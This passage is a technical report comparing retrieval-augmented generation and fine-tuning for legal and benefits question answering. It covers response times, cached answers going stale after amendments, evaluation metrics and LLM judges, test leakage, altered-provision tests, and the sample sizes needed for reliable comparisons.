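| Set-up | Correct | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, closed-book | 8% | 0.68 s |
| Mistral 7B with retrieval | 100% | 1.91 s |
| Mixtral 8x7B, closed-book | 16% | 4.4 s |
| Mixtral 8x7B with the full documents in the prompt | 52% | 12.7 s |

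Retrieval almost tripled Mistral's response time but added only 1.23 seconds. A fine-tuned Mistral would probably take about as long as the closed-book version if its answers were the same length. The test does not show how many of the 50 answers fine-tuning could have corrected.

Retrieval lengthens the wait proportionally more when the answer is short. In *How to Discover Knowledge for FutureG* (2026), a Qwen 2.5 model took 0.31 seconds per question about telecommunications without retrieved text and 1.83 seconds with it, excluding the search itself. A reply that takes 0.31 seconds can contain only a few words, so most of the time with retrieval goes to processing the retrieved text. Retrieval had less effect on the wait when the models were prompted to reason step by step, which makes them write more.

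*RAG or Fine-tuning?* (2025) compared the two methods directly, but on completing computer code. Search took 11 to 116 milliseconds, but adding five retrieved pieces of code lengthened the average prompt from 246 tokens to about 2,500 and cut the server's throughput from 4,031 tokens per second to 874. Fine-tuning had neither effect, though training took 3.5 to 41.4 hours on a server with eight processors, while building a keyword index took two minutes.

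Throughput measures a server's total output, not one user's wait, so each answer did not necessarily take almost five times as long. The figures matter most for a busy service, where longer prompts mean more machines or longer queues. The best retrieval method got 53.8% of completions exactly right, compared with 44.2% for fine-tuning.

Fine-tuned systems can also be faster for reasons other than skipping the search, such as using a smaller model. Training an existing model does not reduce the calculations needed for each token. When Chatzistefanidis and colleagues trained models to negotiate the use of a mobile network, an eight-billion-weight model took 5.58 seconds before training and 5.24 after. The one-billion-weight model's time fell from 2.35 seconds to 1.30, at least partly because it reached agreement in two rounds instead of three.

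An office that replaces a large general model with a small fine-tuned one will probably get faster answers, but it could also use a small model with retrieval. The speed gain is due to fine-tuning only if the small model would not be good enough without it.

Fine-tuning can also reduce the wait by shortening answers. Pellegrini's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model stopped running into its output limit after fine-tuning, which should have made it faster. But training can also lengthen answers, as RAFT does by teaching the model to give its reasons first.

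A fine-tuned system may still need a search if it covers many rules. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, trained a separate adapter on each of 15 research papers and used an embedding search to select the adapter for each question. When the search selected the wrong adapter, the system could do worse than one with a single adapter for all the papers. A system with one adapter for each set of regulations would have the same problem.

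### What the shortcuts cost

Developers can speed up RAG by retrieving fewer passages, but this often saves little time. In *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot*, reducing the passages from seven to three cut the average response time from 10.98 seconds to 10.58. The harm from missing information can outweigh the time saved. *LARAG* (2026) found that, on technical documentation, a system with five passages was faster than one with ten and added less irrelevant material, but its answers covered less of what they should have contained. For the Uzbek assistant, using 25 passages instead of 50 would save Qwen about one second and might leave out the governing provision.

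A system can instead adjust how many passages it uses for each question. *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that uses the search scores to predict how many passages are needed, without another call to a language model. On general-knowledge questions, it finished within five seconds 95% of the time, compared with 30% for a system that always used 20 passages. The share of exactly correct answers fell by two percentage points. An office may accept that loss on questions about opening hours but not on questions about repaying benefits.

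Placing whole documents in the prompt avoids the search but gives the model more text to process. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) found a median response time of 2.82 seconds for this approach, 3.63 for keyword retrieval and 4.00 for embedding retrieval. The averages did not differ significantly across 324 comparisons. The paper suggests that answer length, network delays and reuse of earlier computation can matter as much as the number of input tokens. Chatzistefanidis and colleagues, who ran a larger model on their own processors, waited 12.7 seconds with full documents, so it makes sense for an office to measure response times on its own system.

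Using a smaller generator saves more time than using fewer passages. In the manufacturing test, replacing GPT-5 mini with GPT-5 nano cut the average wait from 12.03 to 9.53 seconds but made the answers less accurate. Danielyan and colleagues accepted a similar trade-off when they deployed Qwen even though Gemma scored higher.

Developers can also drop re-ranking, which may do little harm if the first search already ranks the results well. In *AutoRAGBench*, AI agents designed the retrieval systems. The one built by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 1.9 points above a reference system and took about 0.15 seconds longer. The one built by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored another 2.0 points higher, as search time rose from 0.79 to 1.23 seconds. But the slowest system, at 2.01 seconds, scored lower than several faster ones. GOV.UK Chat has a particular reason to keep re-ranking, which it uses to favour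 current guidance.

Removing steps can also make answers less faithful to their sources. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, a standard system handled 95% of questions within about 7 seconds and scored 0.79 for faithfulness. A slower configuration took up to about 18 seconds and scored 0.93. The fastest configuration took less than 0.3 seconds, but its retrieval was substantially worse.

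### Stored answers and amended rules

Many people ask the same questions, so a system can store an answer and reuse it. *URAG* (Nguyen and Quan, 2025) describes an admissions chatbot that does this for a university in Ho Chi Minh City. The chatbot compares each question with a list of stored questions and returns the stored answer if the similarity is at least 0.9. It searches the documents and generates a new answer only if nothing matches. *HybridRAG* (2026), which also prepares questions and answers from documents in advance, reports faster and better answers than standard RAG.

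A stored answer can outlast the rule it was based on. For example, a tenant asks in December 2024 whether he can object by email to his landlord's notice. The system correctly answers that he needs a signed letter, and stores the answer. On 1 January 2025 the new version of section 574b takes effect, and the index updates overnight. Another tenant then asks the same question about an email he sent that morning. The system saves several seconds by using the stored answer instead of searching the updated index, but it tells him that his objection is invalid, based on a rule that has been repealed.

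Nguyen and Quan link each stored answer to its source document, which helps staff find the answers that need updating. But their lookup procedure does not check whether the document has changed, so an old answer remains in use until someone updates it.

In *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Shah (2026) measured the risk of reusing stored answers by changing numbers in documents after a system had stored answers based on them. One version reused an answer whenever two questions were similar. Another also searched again and checked whether the passages and their versions matched and whether the new passages contained the main words of the stored answer. Shah used HotpotQA and mtRAG, a set of conversations. The waiting times cover every kind of question Shah tested, but the error rates cover only the questions about changed documents.

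| | HotpotQA | mtRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait, no stored answers | 1.09 s | 1.13 s |
| Median wait, similarity only | 0.56 s | 0.65 s |
| Median wait, all checks | 1.05 s | 1.06 s |
| Questions given a wrong stored answer, similarity only | 35% | 51.5% |
| Questions given a wrong stored answer, all checks | 0% | 1.5% |

The checks prevented nearly all the errors but also removed nearly all the time savings. However, some of the errors did not come from changed documents. On mtRAG, 88% of the reused answers were wrong when the same question was repeated and nothing had changed, compared with 91% after a change. On HotpotQA the figures were 37% and 56%, so the effect of outdated text is clearer there. Stored answers also repeat any mistake the generator made the first time.

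A flaw in the checks caused part of the slowdown. The system rejected many answers it could have reused because their wording varied in harmless ways. On repeated HotpotQA questions, the share that received a stored answer fell from 41% to 4%. Shah expects a simple correction to restore much of that.

Reusing answers would also save more time in a slower system, because searching again is quick compared with writing a new answer. Suppose a legal assistant takes 30 seconds per answer, including one second for the search. If it searched again for every question but could safely reuse an answer for 40% of them, the average wait would fall to 18.4 seconds (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 30).

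The version check probably matters more for legal text than it did in Shah's tests, where comparing words prevented almost all the errors on its own. That comparison accepts a stored answer if at least 60% of its main words appear in the new passages. But an amendment can reverse the outcome by changing a single word, such as "written" to "text" in section 574b. A stored answer with nine of its ten main words still in the passages would pass, even if the amendment had made it wrong.

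A safer design stores the identifier and version of every provision behind an answer. The system reuses the answer only if the same versions were in force on the date relevant to the new question. It can then reuse the signed-letter answer for an objection sent in December 2024 but not for one sent in January 2025. The system should still search again, because Parliament may have added an exception in a provision that the stored answer didn't use.

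Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, use age to decide when an answer is too old. Their system returns a stored answer in 5 milliseconds if it estimates that the chance of the answer being outdated is no more than 10%. They found that web pages about slow-changing facts, including policies, had a half-life of 16 days, meaning that half would change in that time. They assume that answers go out of date 1.5 times as fast as pages, so the chance after t days is

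P = 1 − 2^(−1.5t ÷ 16)

The estimated chance that an answer is outdated reaches 10% after about 39 hours. This estimate is cautious, because only 34% of the page changes examined in the study affected the correct answer. But when a law changes on a fixed date, an answer's age is a poor guide to whether it is outdated. At 1 a.m. on 1 January 2025, the formula would give a two-hour-old answer about the tenant's email only a 0.5% chance of being outdated, although the law had changed at midnight.

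Two questions can also look alike but ask about different things. Mansoor and colleagues collected 20 such pairs. All 20 passed the similarity test, and a further check for mismatched names caught 15 of them. For example, a question about an overpayment of new-style ESA could look like one about an overpayment of personal independence payment, but the answers differ.

### Reusing the work of reading

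A system can also store the work a model does when it reads a prompt. As the model reads, it calculates a set of numbers for each token and uses them when writing later tokens. If the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, the model can reuse those numbers without changing its answer. A university whose regulations fit in one prompt could therefore have the model read them once and reuse the result for every question. This saves only reading time, so it could cut the Uzbek assistant's wait by at most about 8% with Qwen or 23% with Gemma, not counting the time saved if it made a search unnecessary.

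The saved numbers become outdated when the text changes. An amendment near the beginning affects the numbers for everything after it, so developers cannot replace only the numbers for the amended section. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, tested whether a model could work from outdated numbers if it also received a correction. On questions that combined two facts, an eight-billion-weight Llama model used the correction only about a third of the time. After 512 revisions, it used the right one less than a tenth of the time.

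The model used a correction more than 90% of the time when the correction included the question it answered, but only 10% of the time when it gave a new value without the question. An amending act usually gives only the new wording, without stating the questions it affects, so a model might well ignore it. When corrections included the question, the model also accepted false ones almost as readily as true ones.

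Shepard recommends rebuilding the saved reading whenever its source changes. Rebuilding an ordinary saved reading takes one pass through the text, which a university could easily run after each amendment. Some systems instead train a compressed version, which uses less memory but takes far more computation to rebuild. Of the updates that preserved its quality, the least demanding took about half as much computation as training it again from scratch.

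### Repeated searches

Some questions need more than one search. These can be handled by an agent, a model that searches, reads the results and decides whether to search again. Each round adds time for searching, reading, and writing the model's reasoning and next query. If a round involves 0.5 seconds of search, one second of reading and 150 tokens of writing at 50 tokens per second, it takes 4.5 seconds. Three rounds would add 13.5 seconds before the final answer began.

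*LatentRAG* (2026) measured this with two such systems, Search-R1 and AutoRefine. Both took about 15 times as long as RAG with a single search, and writing thoughts and queries accounted for about 90% of that time. The remaining steps took about 1.5 times as long as single-search RAG. *LatentRAG*'s method reduces the delay by training the model to form the thoughts and queries internally instead of writing them out.

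A smaller model makes each round faster, but it may search and read less well. In 2025, Chatzistefanidis and colleagues had agents answer 30 questions about the state of a mobile network by searching its records as often as they needed. A Llama model with 70 billion weights took 12.2 seconds and scored 3.2 out of 5, while the version with 8 billion weights took 1.2 seconds and scored 1.7. GPT-4.1 mini scored highest, at 3.6, and took 8.8 seconds. Most of the smaller Llama model's errors came from irrelevant search results.

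Repeated searches are useful in law because one provision often leads to another. If a claimant asks both whether she must repay her ESA and whether she can appeal, the system can run both searches at the same time. But in Fan and colleagues' inheritance case, the searches had to run one after another, because the model had to find out that the rule on wills had changed in 2021 before it could choose which period to search.

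An office can limit the delay by using an agent only for questions that need one. If one question in ten goes to an agent that takes 15 times as long as a single search, the average wait becomes 2.4 times that of a single search (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 15). The other nine users wait no longer than before, except for the time needed to sort the questions.

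## How to test which method works

A metric can rank systems wrongly if it measures something other than what users need. RePASs, the score that Deußer and colleagues used for their generators, is an example. Gokhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RIRAG*, introduced it with a set of 27,869 questions about the rulebooks of Abu Dhabi Global Market. It needs no reference answers, because it compares each answer with the passages that the search returned:

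RePASs = (entailment − contradiction + obligation coverage + 1) ÷ 3

For the first two terms, a small classifier compares every sentence of the answer with every sentence of the passages. It estimates how likely the passage sentence is to support the answer sentence (entailment) and how likely the two are to contradict each other. The software keeps the highest entailment and contradiction scores for each answer sentence, then averages each type of score across the answer's sentences. Obligation coverage is the share of the obligations in the passages that the answer also states.

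Deußer and colleagues ran two of their models with and without retrieved passages. They scored both sets of answers against the retrieved passages, which the models had not seen in the runs without retrieval.

| Model | Passages | Entailment | Contradiction | Coverage | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 0.883 | 0.081 | 0.169 | 0.657 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Retrieved | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.301 | 0.668 |
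| Teuken-7B | None | 0.836 | 0.096 | 0.247 | 0.662 |
| Teuken-7B | Retrieved | 0.944 | 0.256 | 0.332 | 0.673 |

For Qwen without passages, the formula gives (0.883 − 0.081 + 0.169 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.657. Retrieval raised coverage by 0.132 but also raised the contradiction term by 0.108, which cancelled most of the gain. The final score rose by only 0.011, even though the answers written without passages misstated obligations and cited nothing.

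Vague answers score well because they contain little that the classifier could mark as a contradiction, and some sentence in the passages will usually support a general statement. Suppose a compliance officer asks what to do about a suspicious transaction, and the system replies only that firms must follow the rules that apply to them. If a passage fully supports that sentence, the answer scores (1 − 0 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.667 without stating a single obligation. Qwen scored almost the same with retrieval. Gokhan and colleagues also scored answers written by the regulator's experts. These covered every obligation and scored 0.81, but their contradiction term was 0.33, four times that of Qwen with no passages.

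The closed-book run is a control that affects how to interpret the study's other results. RAFT raised Qwen's RePASs score by 0.057, five times as much as retrieval did. A reader who relied on RePASs would conclude that training a model to read passages helps far more than supplying them. Deußer and colleagues therefore advise against ranking systems by RePASs alone and recommend reporting a closed-book baseline with it. Of the three terms in RePASs, only coverage clearly separated the closed-book run from the run with retrieval.

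Developers can also exploit the formula. Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos (2024), in *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025*, used the metric's software to find the obligations in the retrieved passages, then joined those sentences and submitted them as the answer. The result scored 0.947, although it often did not address the question. They quote a score of 0.859 for human experts. When they had GPT-4o mini turn each obligation into a proper reply, the score fell to 0.562. Gokhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The First Workshop on Regulatory NLP*, report that the two best teams in the same competition scored 0.973 and 0.971 on 446 hidden questions. They list an "identity function", which returns its input unchanged, among the winning team's methods.

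### When the judge's instructions change

An LLM judge can detect that a pasted list of obligations doesn't answer the question, but its marks depend heavily on its instructions. In the Milan thesis on energy rules, the judge gave correct refusals very low marks under Pellegrini's first prompt. He then wrote a second prompt, which set a baseline of 6 out of 10 for correct refusals and severe penalties for unsupported answers. When he used it to re-mark the same answers from one system, the larger Gemma model with retrieval, the system's final score rose from 3.97 to 5.80.

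Credit for refusals can explain most of this. Gemma correctly refused in 283 of 720 replies. If the new prompt raised the accuracy mark for each of those refusals from 1 to 6, the average would rise by 1.97 points (283 × 5 ÷ 720). The actual rise was 1.75, and harsher marks for unsupported answers could account for the difference.

But entity recall, which makes up a fifth of the final score, rose from 1.72 to 3.33. It is the share of the nouns, names and numbers in the reference answer that also appear in the system's answer, multiplied by ten. A short program calculates it without using the judge, so it should have stayed the same.

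Pellegrini gives no reason, but the refusals could be one. Gemma refused 350 times, correctly or not, and a refusal contains almost none of the expected words. If the first average counted those 350 replies as zero and the second left them out, entity recall would rise to 1.72 × 720 ÷ 370 = 3.35, very close to the published figure. The final score also supports this explanation. It combines 80% of the judge's average with 20% of entity recall, and those weights reproduce the first score but give 5.56 for the second instead of 5.80. The averages for the two runs therefore probably cover different sets of replies, which would explain part of the rise.

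The new prompt could also have reversed the thesis's ranking. Under the first prompt, the larger Gemma model had a final score of 3.97 with retrieval and 4.83 with fine-tuning. Re-marking with the new prompt raised the retrieval score to 5.80, but Pellegrini did not re-mark the fine-tuned answers, so the 5.80 and the 4.83 are not comparable. An office that changes its judge's prompt has to re-mark every system's answers.

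Pellegrini also used the judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, to filter the examples from which he drew the training and test sets. The fine-tuned models were therefore trained on answers that the judge had already accepted. The effect was probably small, since the filter removed only 54 of 1,008 examples, but using different models for filtering and judging would have avoided it.

### Checking a judge against people

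Studies that use a judge usually compare some of its marks with those of human experts. Three legal studies report the results in different ways:

| Study | What people checked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Prior and colleagues (German law) | 192 answers to 48 questions | Kappa of 0.75, average error 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Danielyan and colleagues (Uzbek law) | 52 questions | Rank correlation of 0.70, average error 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 10 |
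| Butler and Butler (Australian criminal law) | Sample size not given | 99% accuracy |

The 99% is not necessarily better than the 0.75. Butler and Butler asked their judge only yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer implied the reference answer. About 81% of the answers in their test were correct, so a judge that approved everything would have been right about 81% of the time on that question. Kappa removes the agreement that two markers would reach by chance:

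kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of questions about statutes, reports enough detail to show the difference. People marked 72.0% of one model's answers correct, and the judge passed 62.1%. They agreed on 88.3% of the answers. Chance alone would produce 55.3% agreement (0.720 × 0.621 + 0.280 × 0.379), so kappa is about 0.74, close to the German figure.

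Rank correlation has a different weakness, because a judge that took two points off every answer would still rank them perfectly. The average errors are easier to compare. An error of 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 10 is 14% of the range, and the German judge's error of 0.12 is 12% of its range, so the two judges may be about equally accurate.

Average agreement between the judge and the expert can also hide errors that favour one method. Prior and colleagues found that this agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.73 to 0.81 for answers from their RAG systems but only 0.59 to 0.64 for closed-book and web-search answers. A comparison of retrieval with a fine-tuned closed-book model would therefore include answers of a kind the judge grades less reliably. The judge also agreed with the expert much more often about the outcome (0.86) than about whether the answer identified the right provisions (0.55),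 so an office should have people check the citations.

In *Beyond Case Law*, nearly all the judge's errors came from being too strict. It failed answers that people had accepted in 10.8% of all cases, and passed answers that people had rejected in only 0.9%. It was especially strict with answers that were accurate but left out detail. If fine-tuning makes a model's answers shorter, such a judge could give the model a lower score even when its answers are just as correct.

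An office can correct for this by marking a sample by hand. In that test, the judge passed 85% of the answers that people accepted and failed 96.8% of those they rejected. If it passed 70% of another system's answers and made errors at the same rates, the corrected share would be

(0.70 + 0.968 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.968 − 1) = 82%

The office needs a separate sample for each system, because the judge may treat the systems' styles differently. Each sample should be large enough to give reliable figures. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared such judges with an expert on 30 documents from human rights cases. Agreement was mostly only fair, and the paper describes the sample as too small for reliable figures.

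Breaking the reference answer into separate issues also makes judging easier to check. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), Korean lawyers and ten language models marked whether answers to 44 problems covered each issue and reached the right conclusion on it. The stronger models' marks matched the lawyers' well, but those of the weaker open models did not. For the new-style ESA question, the issues would include whether the department can recover an overpayment caused by its own mistake and whether it must revise the award first. An institution that must keep its data in-house may have only a weaker model to use as a judge, so it will need to mark more answers by hand.

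### Keeping test answers out of the training data

A test can overstate what training achieves if the training examples reveal the test answers, which is called leakage. The Abu Dhabi questions, which GPT-4 wrote from passages in 40 documents, had this problem because the published training and test sets shared documents. The same passage could supply a question to each set, so a retriever that had learned to find it in training had an advantage on the test.

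Deußer and colleagues divided the data again by document, with 32 documents in the training set, six in the validation set and two in the test set. They discarded 989 pairs of questions and passages because the question needed passages from more than one set. They found no remaining overlap when they compared the wording. When they compared embeddings, they flagged 139 pairs of questions, but these turned out to concern different obligations in similar language.

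The new split leaves fewer questions that need several passages, which are common in real compliance work, and its scores can't be compared with earlier ones. The team did not measure how much the leakage had inflated those earlier scores. It also used the six validation documents both to decide how long to train the retriever and to report its results, which may slightly overstate the retriever's performance. It has not used the two test documents.

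Splitting by document is right for a retriever or a RAFT generator, which should learn to handle new text. It would be an unfair test of a closed-book model, which cannot recall a rule that was missing from its training data. Developers should train that model on every provision in the collection but hold back the test questions, which should use new facts and wording. Otherwise a model could pass by repeating answers from its training, as the OpenAI models did with Wu and colleagues' news questions.

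The source of the questions can also bias a test. Danielyan and colleagues took 384 of the 504 questions in the Uzbek test from legal experts, 60 from users' searches and 60 from conversations that users had rated positively. Highly rated conversations favour the system that produced them, so an office should also include some that users rated badly or abandoned. If it trains a retriever on users' conversations, it needs to exclude the ones used in the test.

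### Eight set-ups and five kinds of question

An institution can separate the effects of retrieval and training by testing two models, the original and the fine-tuned version, in four ways each:

1. closed-book;
2. with the passages that its own search returns;
3. with the correct provision;
4. with a deliberately altered version of that provision.

*GPBam*, the German public law test, uses a similar design for untrained models. It gives them the same cases with no legal text, with ten or fifty retrieved passages, and with the full text of every provision cited in the model solution.

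All eight set-ups should use the same questions and, where possible, the same instructions. The fine-tuned model should receive the same retrieved passages as the original model. Pellegrini ensured this by running the search once and reusing the saved results for every model. If the institution is considering two kinds of training, such as ordinary fine-tuning and RAFT, it should test a separate model for each.

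The questions should be of five kinds, which the examples below illustrate.

| Kind | Example | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Can the office recover new-style ESA that it overpaid by mistake? | Yes, once it has revised the award |
| Newly amended | A tenant objected to his landlord's notice by email in February 2025. Was that form valid? | Yes |
| Historical | A careless audit in March 2020 cost a company €1.2 million. Can it recover the full loss from the auditor? | No, only €1 million |
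| Unanswerable | Will the department decide not to recover my overpayment? | The rules leave this to the department |
| False premise | How do I apply for the write-off that follows after a year? | There is no such write-off |

For a current model, the questions about newly amended rules should cover a change made after its training cut-off, and the old and new rules should lead to different outcomes, as in Prior and colleagues' test.

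The test is fairer if its unanswerable questions cannot be answered from either the index or the training material. If the office only removes some documents from the index, a closed-book model may still answer correctly from its training, and the test would count that as a failure. The office can still use questions with missing documents to test whether its retrieval system refuses to answer, but it should report those results separately.

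For every reply, the office should record:

- whether it is correct and complete;
- whether the supplied text supports it;
- whether it applies the right version of the law;
- whether it is a refusal, and if so, whether it should have been;
- how long it took.

Separate marks make it easier than a single score to see why an answer is wrong. For example, if an answer about past law is wrong, the version mark shows whether the model applied today's law. To test whether the model can identify the older rule at all, the office could copy Huang and colleagues' quiz on which statute a provision comes from, which took half of its 50 provisions from the old statutes and half from the new code. If a model passes this test but still applies the wrong statute to a case, helping it match statutes to dates matters more than teaching it new facts.

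Refusals need their own count because offices value them differently. Suppose one system answers 85 questions correctly and 15 wrongly, while another answers 75 correctly and 5 wrongly and refuses 20. The first gives ten more correct answers but also ten more wrong ones. The second is better for an office that thinks a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good. The office should decide how to weigh them before it sees the results.

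The test should report the median delay and the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of answers arrive. If one question in ten goes to a slow agent, the median may barely change, but the 95th percentile will show the long waits. The test should run all the systems on the same hardware, at both quiet and busy times, and measure the delay until the user can read the complete answer.

The office should repeat the test after each amendment, using new questions about the changed rule and a fixed sample of questions about rules that have not changed. The fixed sample shows whether the update has made other answers worse. The office should also record how many days pass between the new rule taking effect and the first correct answer, which includes any delay in rewriting guidance as well as in indexing or training. Staff have to update the reference answers too, or the judge will mark correct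 answers about the new rule as wrong.

### Changing a provision on purpose

When a model answers correctly with the right provision in its prompt, it may have used that text or recalled the provision from training. Testers can distinguish the two by changing the text in the prompt and checking whether the answer follows the change. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) does this with simple facts. It puts a false statement about a country's capital in the prompt, asks for the capital, and compares the probabilities the model gives to the false city and the real one.

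A legal version could use the limit on an auditor's liability in the German Commercial Code, which was €1 million in March 2020 and is now €1.5 million. The office changes the figure in the supplied text to €1.3 million, which was never the law, and asks how much a company can claim today for a loss of €2 million. It tells the model to apply the supplied text. The reply then reveals where the figure came from:

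- €1.3 million: the model used the supplied text.
- €1.5 million: it remembered the current law.
- €1 million: it remembered the old law.
- Any other figure: it misread the text or invented a limit.

The changed figure should differ from every real version, because otherwise a model could give it from memory. The model must also know the real rule. If it had never learned the €1.5 million limit, its use of the altered text would show little about how it handles a conflict between the text and its memory. The office should therefore select questions that both models answer correctly closed-book.

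Suppose 40 questions pass that check. The original model answers 38 from the altered text and 2 from memory, while the fine-tuned model answers 31 from the text and 9 from memory. In that case, fine-tuning has made the model more likely to answer from memory instead of the text it is given. Goyal and colleagues found the same effect when models were fine-tuned on general instructions.

The position of the altered provision can matter too. *Memory vs. Context?* varies how much other text separates the false statement from the question. An office can do the same by placing the altered provision at different points among the passages its search normally returns. The office should change every passage that repeats the figure, or the model may find the real figure elsewhere in the prompt.

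Some models may apply the altered figure and warn that it differs from the law in their training data. This behaviour is useful and needs a separate category. A high score does not show that a system is safe, because a model that follows whatever text it receives will also follow an outdated provision. The altered provisions need to stay out of the live index for the same reason.

### How many questions are enough

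If a system answers 80% of 150 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 150) = 0.064

or about 6 points either way. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 86%. The margin shrinks slowly as the test grows:

| Questions | Margin at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30 | 14.3 points |
| 150 | 6.4 points |
| 500 | 3.5 points |
| 1,500 | 2.0 points |

Dividing 150 questions equally among the five kinds leaves only 30 of each, so the office could detect only large differences between them. The 95th percentile for delay would depend on the seven or eight slowest answers. Even if the system gave no wrong answers to the 150 questions, its true error rate could be as high as 2%.

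Published comparisons often don't account for these margins. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public ranking of language models and, after correcting for the number of comparisons, found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

Comparing systems on the same questions helps, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. Suppose retrieval gets 120 of 150 questions right and fine-tuning 108, a difference of 8 points. If each system had answered a different set of questions, the margin on that difference would be 9.6 points, so chance could explain it. On the same questions, only those that one system gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to the difference. If retrieval alone is right on 18 and fine-tuning alone on 6, the margin is

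1.96 × √(18 + 6 − 12² ÷ 150) ÷ 150 = 0.063

The difference of 8 points is now larger than its margin of 6.3. Pairing helps less when the systems disagree more often. If the disagreements split 36 to 24 instead of 18 to 6, the difference would still be 8 points, but the margin would be 10.

This also allows an office to choose the size of its test in advance. If δ is the smallest difference that matters and d is the share of questions on which only one system is right, the number of questions needed is approximately

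n = 7.84 × (d − δ²) ÷ δ²

The constant gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With d = 0.16, the office would need about 190 questions to detect a difference of 8 points and about 490 to detect one of 5 points.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Running each question five times, as Pellegrini did, shows how consistent a model is, but 720 answers to 144 questions provide less evidence than answers to 720 different questions. Questions about the same provision also overlap. In Prior and colleagues' test, 39 of the 312 questions concerned the same amendment as another question. If an office writes three questions about each provision and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, its 150 questions provide only as much evidence as 75 independent ones, and the margin grows from 6.4 points to 9.1. *A Calibrated Instrument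 for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. With errors that large, a reported margin of 6 points would really be 10 to 15.

That paper also describes two checks that an office could use. The first compares two sets of answers from the same model, where any difference must be noise. The second tests whether the evaluation detects an effect known to exist. For legal questions, giving the model the correct provision should greatly improve its answers about a new amendment. If the score barely changes, as RePASs barely changed when Deußer and colleagues added retrieval, the office should change its metric before comparing anything else.

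### Which results favour which method

Suppose a benefits office tests each model on 200 answerable questions and gets these results. The last row gives the share of altered provisions that each model followed.

| | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, correct | 35% | 58% |
| Retrieved passages, correct | 76% | 81% |
| Correct provision, correct | 92% | 93% |
| Altered provision, followed | 95% | 78% |

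Fine-tuning taught the model a good deal, raising its closed-book score by 23 points. With retrieved passages, the gain is only 5 points, which could be chance if the models disagree on 15% of the questions. The original model scores 16 points lower with passages from the office's search than with the correct provision. The fine-tuned model also ignores altered text more often. This office should keep the original model and improve the search.

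Retrieval alone is the best choice if the original model does nearly as well with retrieved passages as with the correct provision, beats the fine-tuned closed-book model on questions about amended and historical law, and declines to answer when the passages don't settle the question. If the original model does badly even with the correct provision, better search will not help much, and the office needs to use a stronger model or train this one to read the law.

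To replace retrieval, fine-tuning alone would need to match it on reworded questions, including those about exceptions, and refuse unanswerable questions at least as reliably. When a rule changes, the retrained model would also have to give the new rule without getting worse on unchanged ones. Fine-tuning is most likely to meet these conditions at a university with a small, stable set of regulations. Students would still need some way to check the answers, and the savings in time or money would have to justify the extra work.

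Combining fine-tuning with retrieval is worthwhile if the fine-tuned model beats the original by more than the margin of error when both are given the same retrieved passages, and does no worse on altered provisions, unanswerable questions and questions with false premises. A higher average alone, like the combination's in the Milan test, would not be enough.
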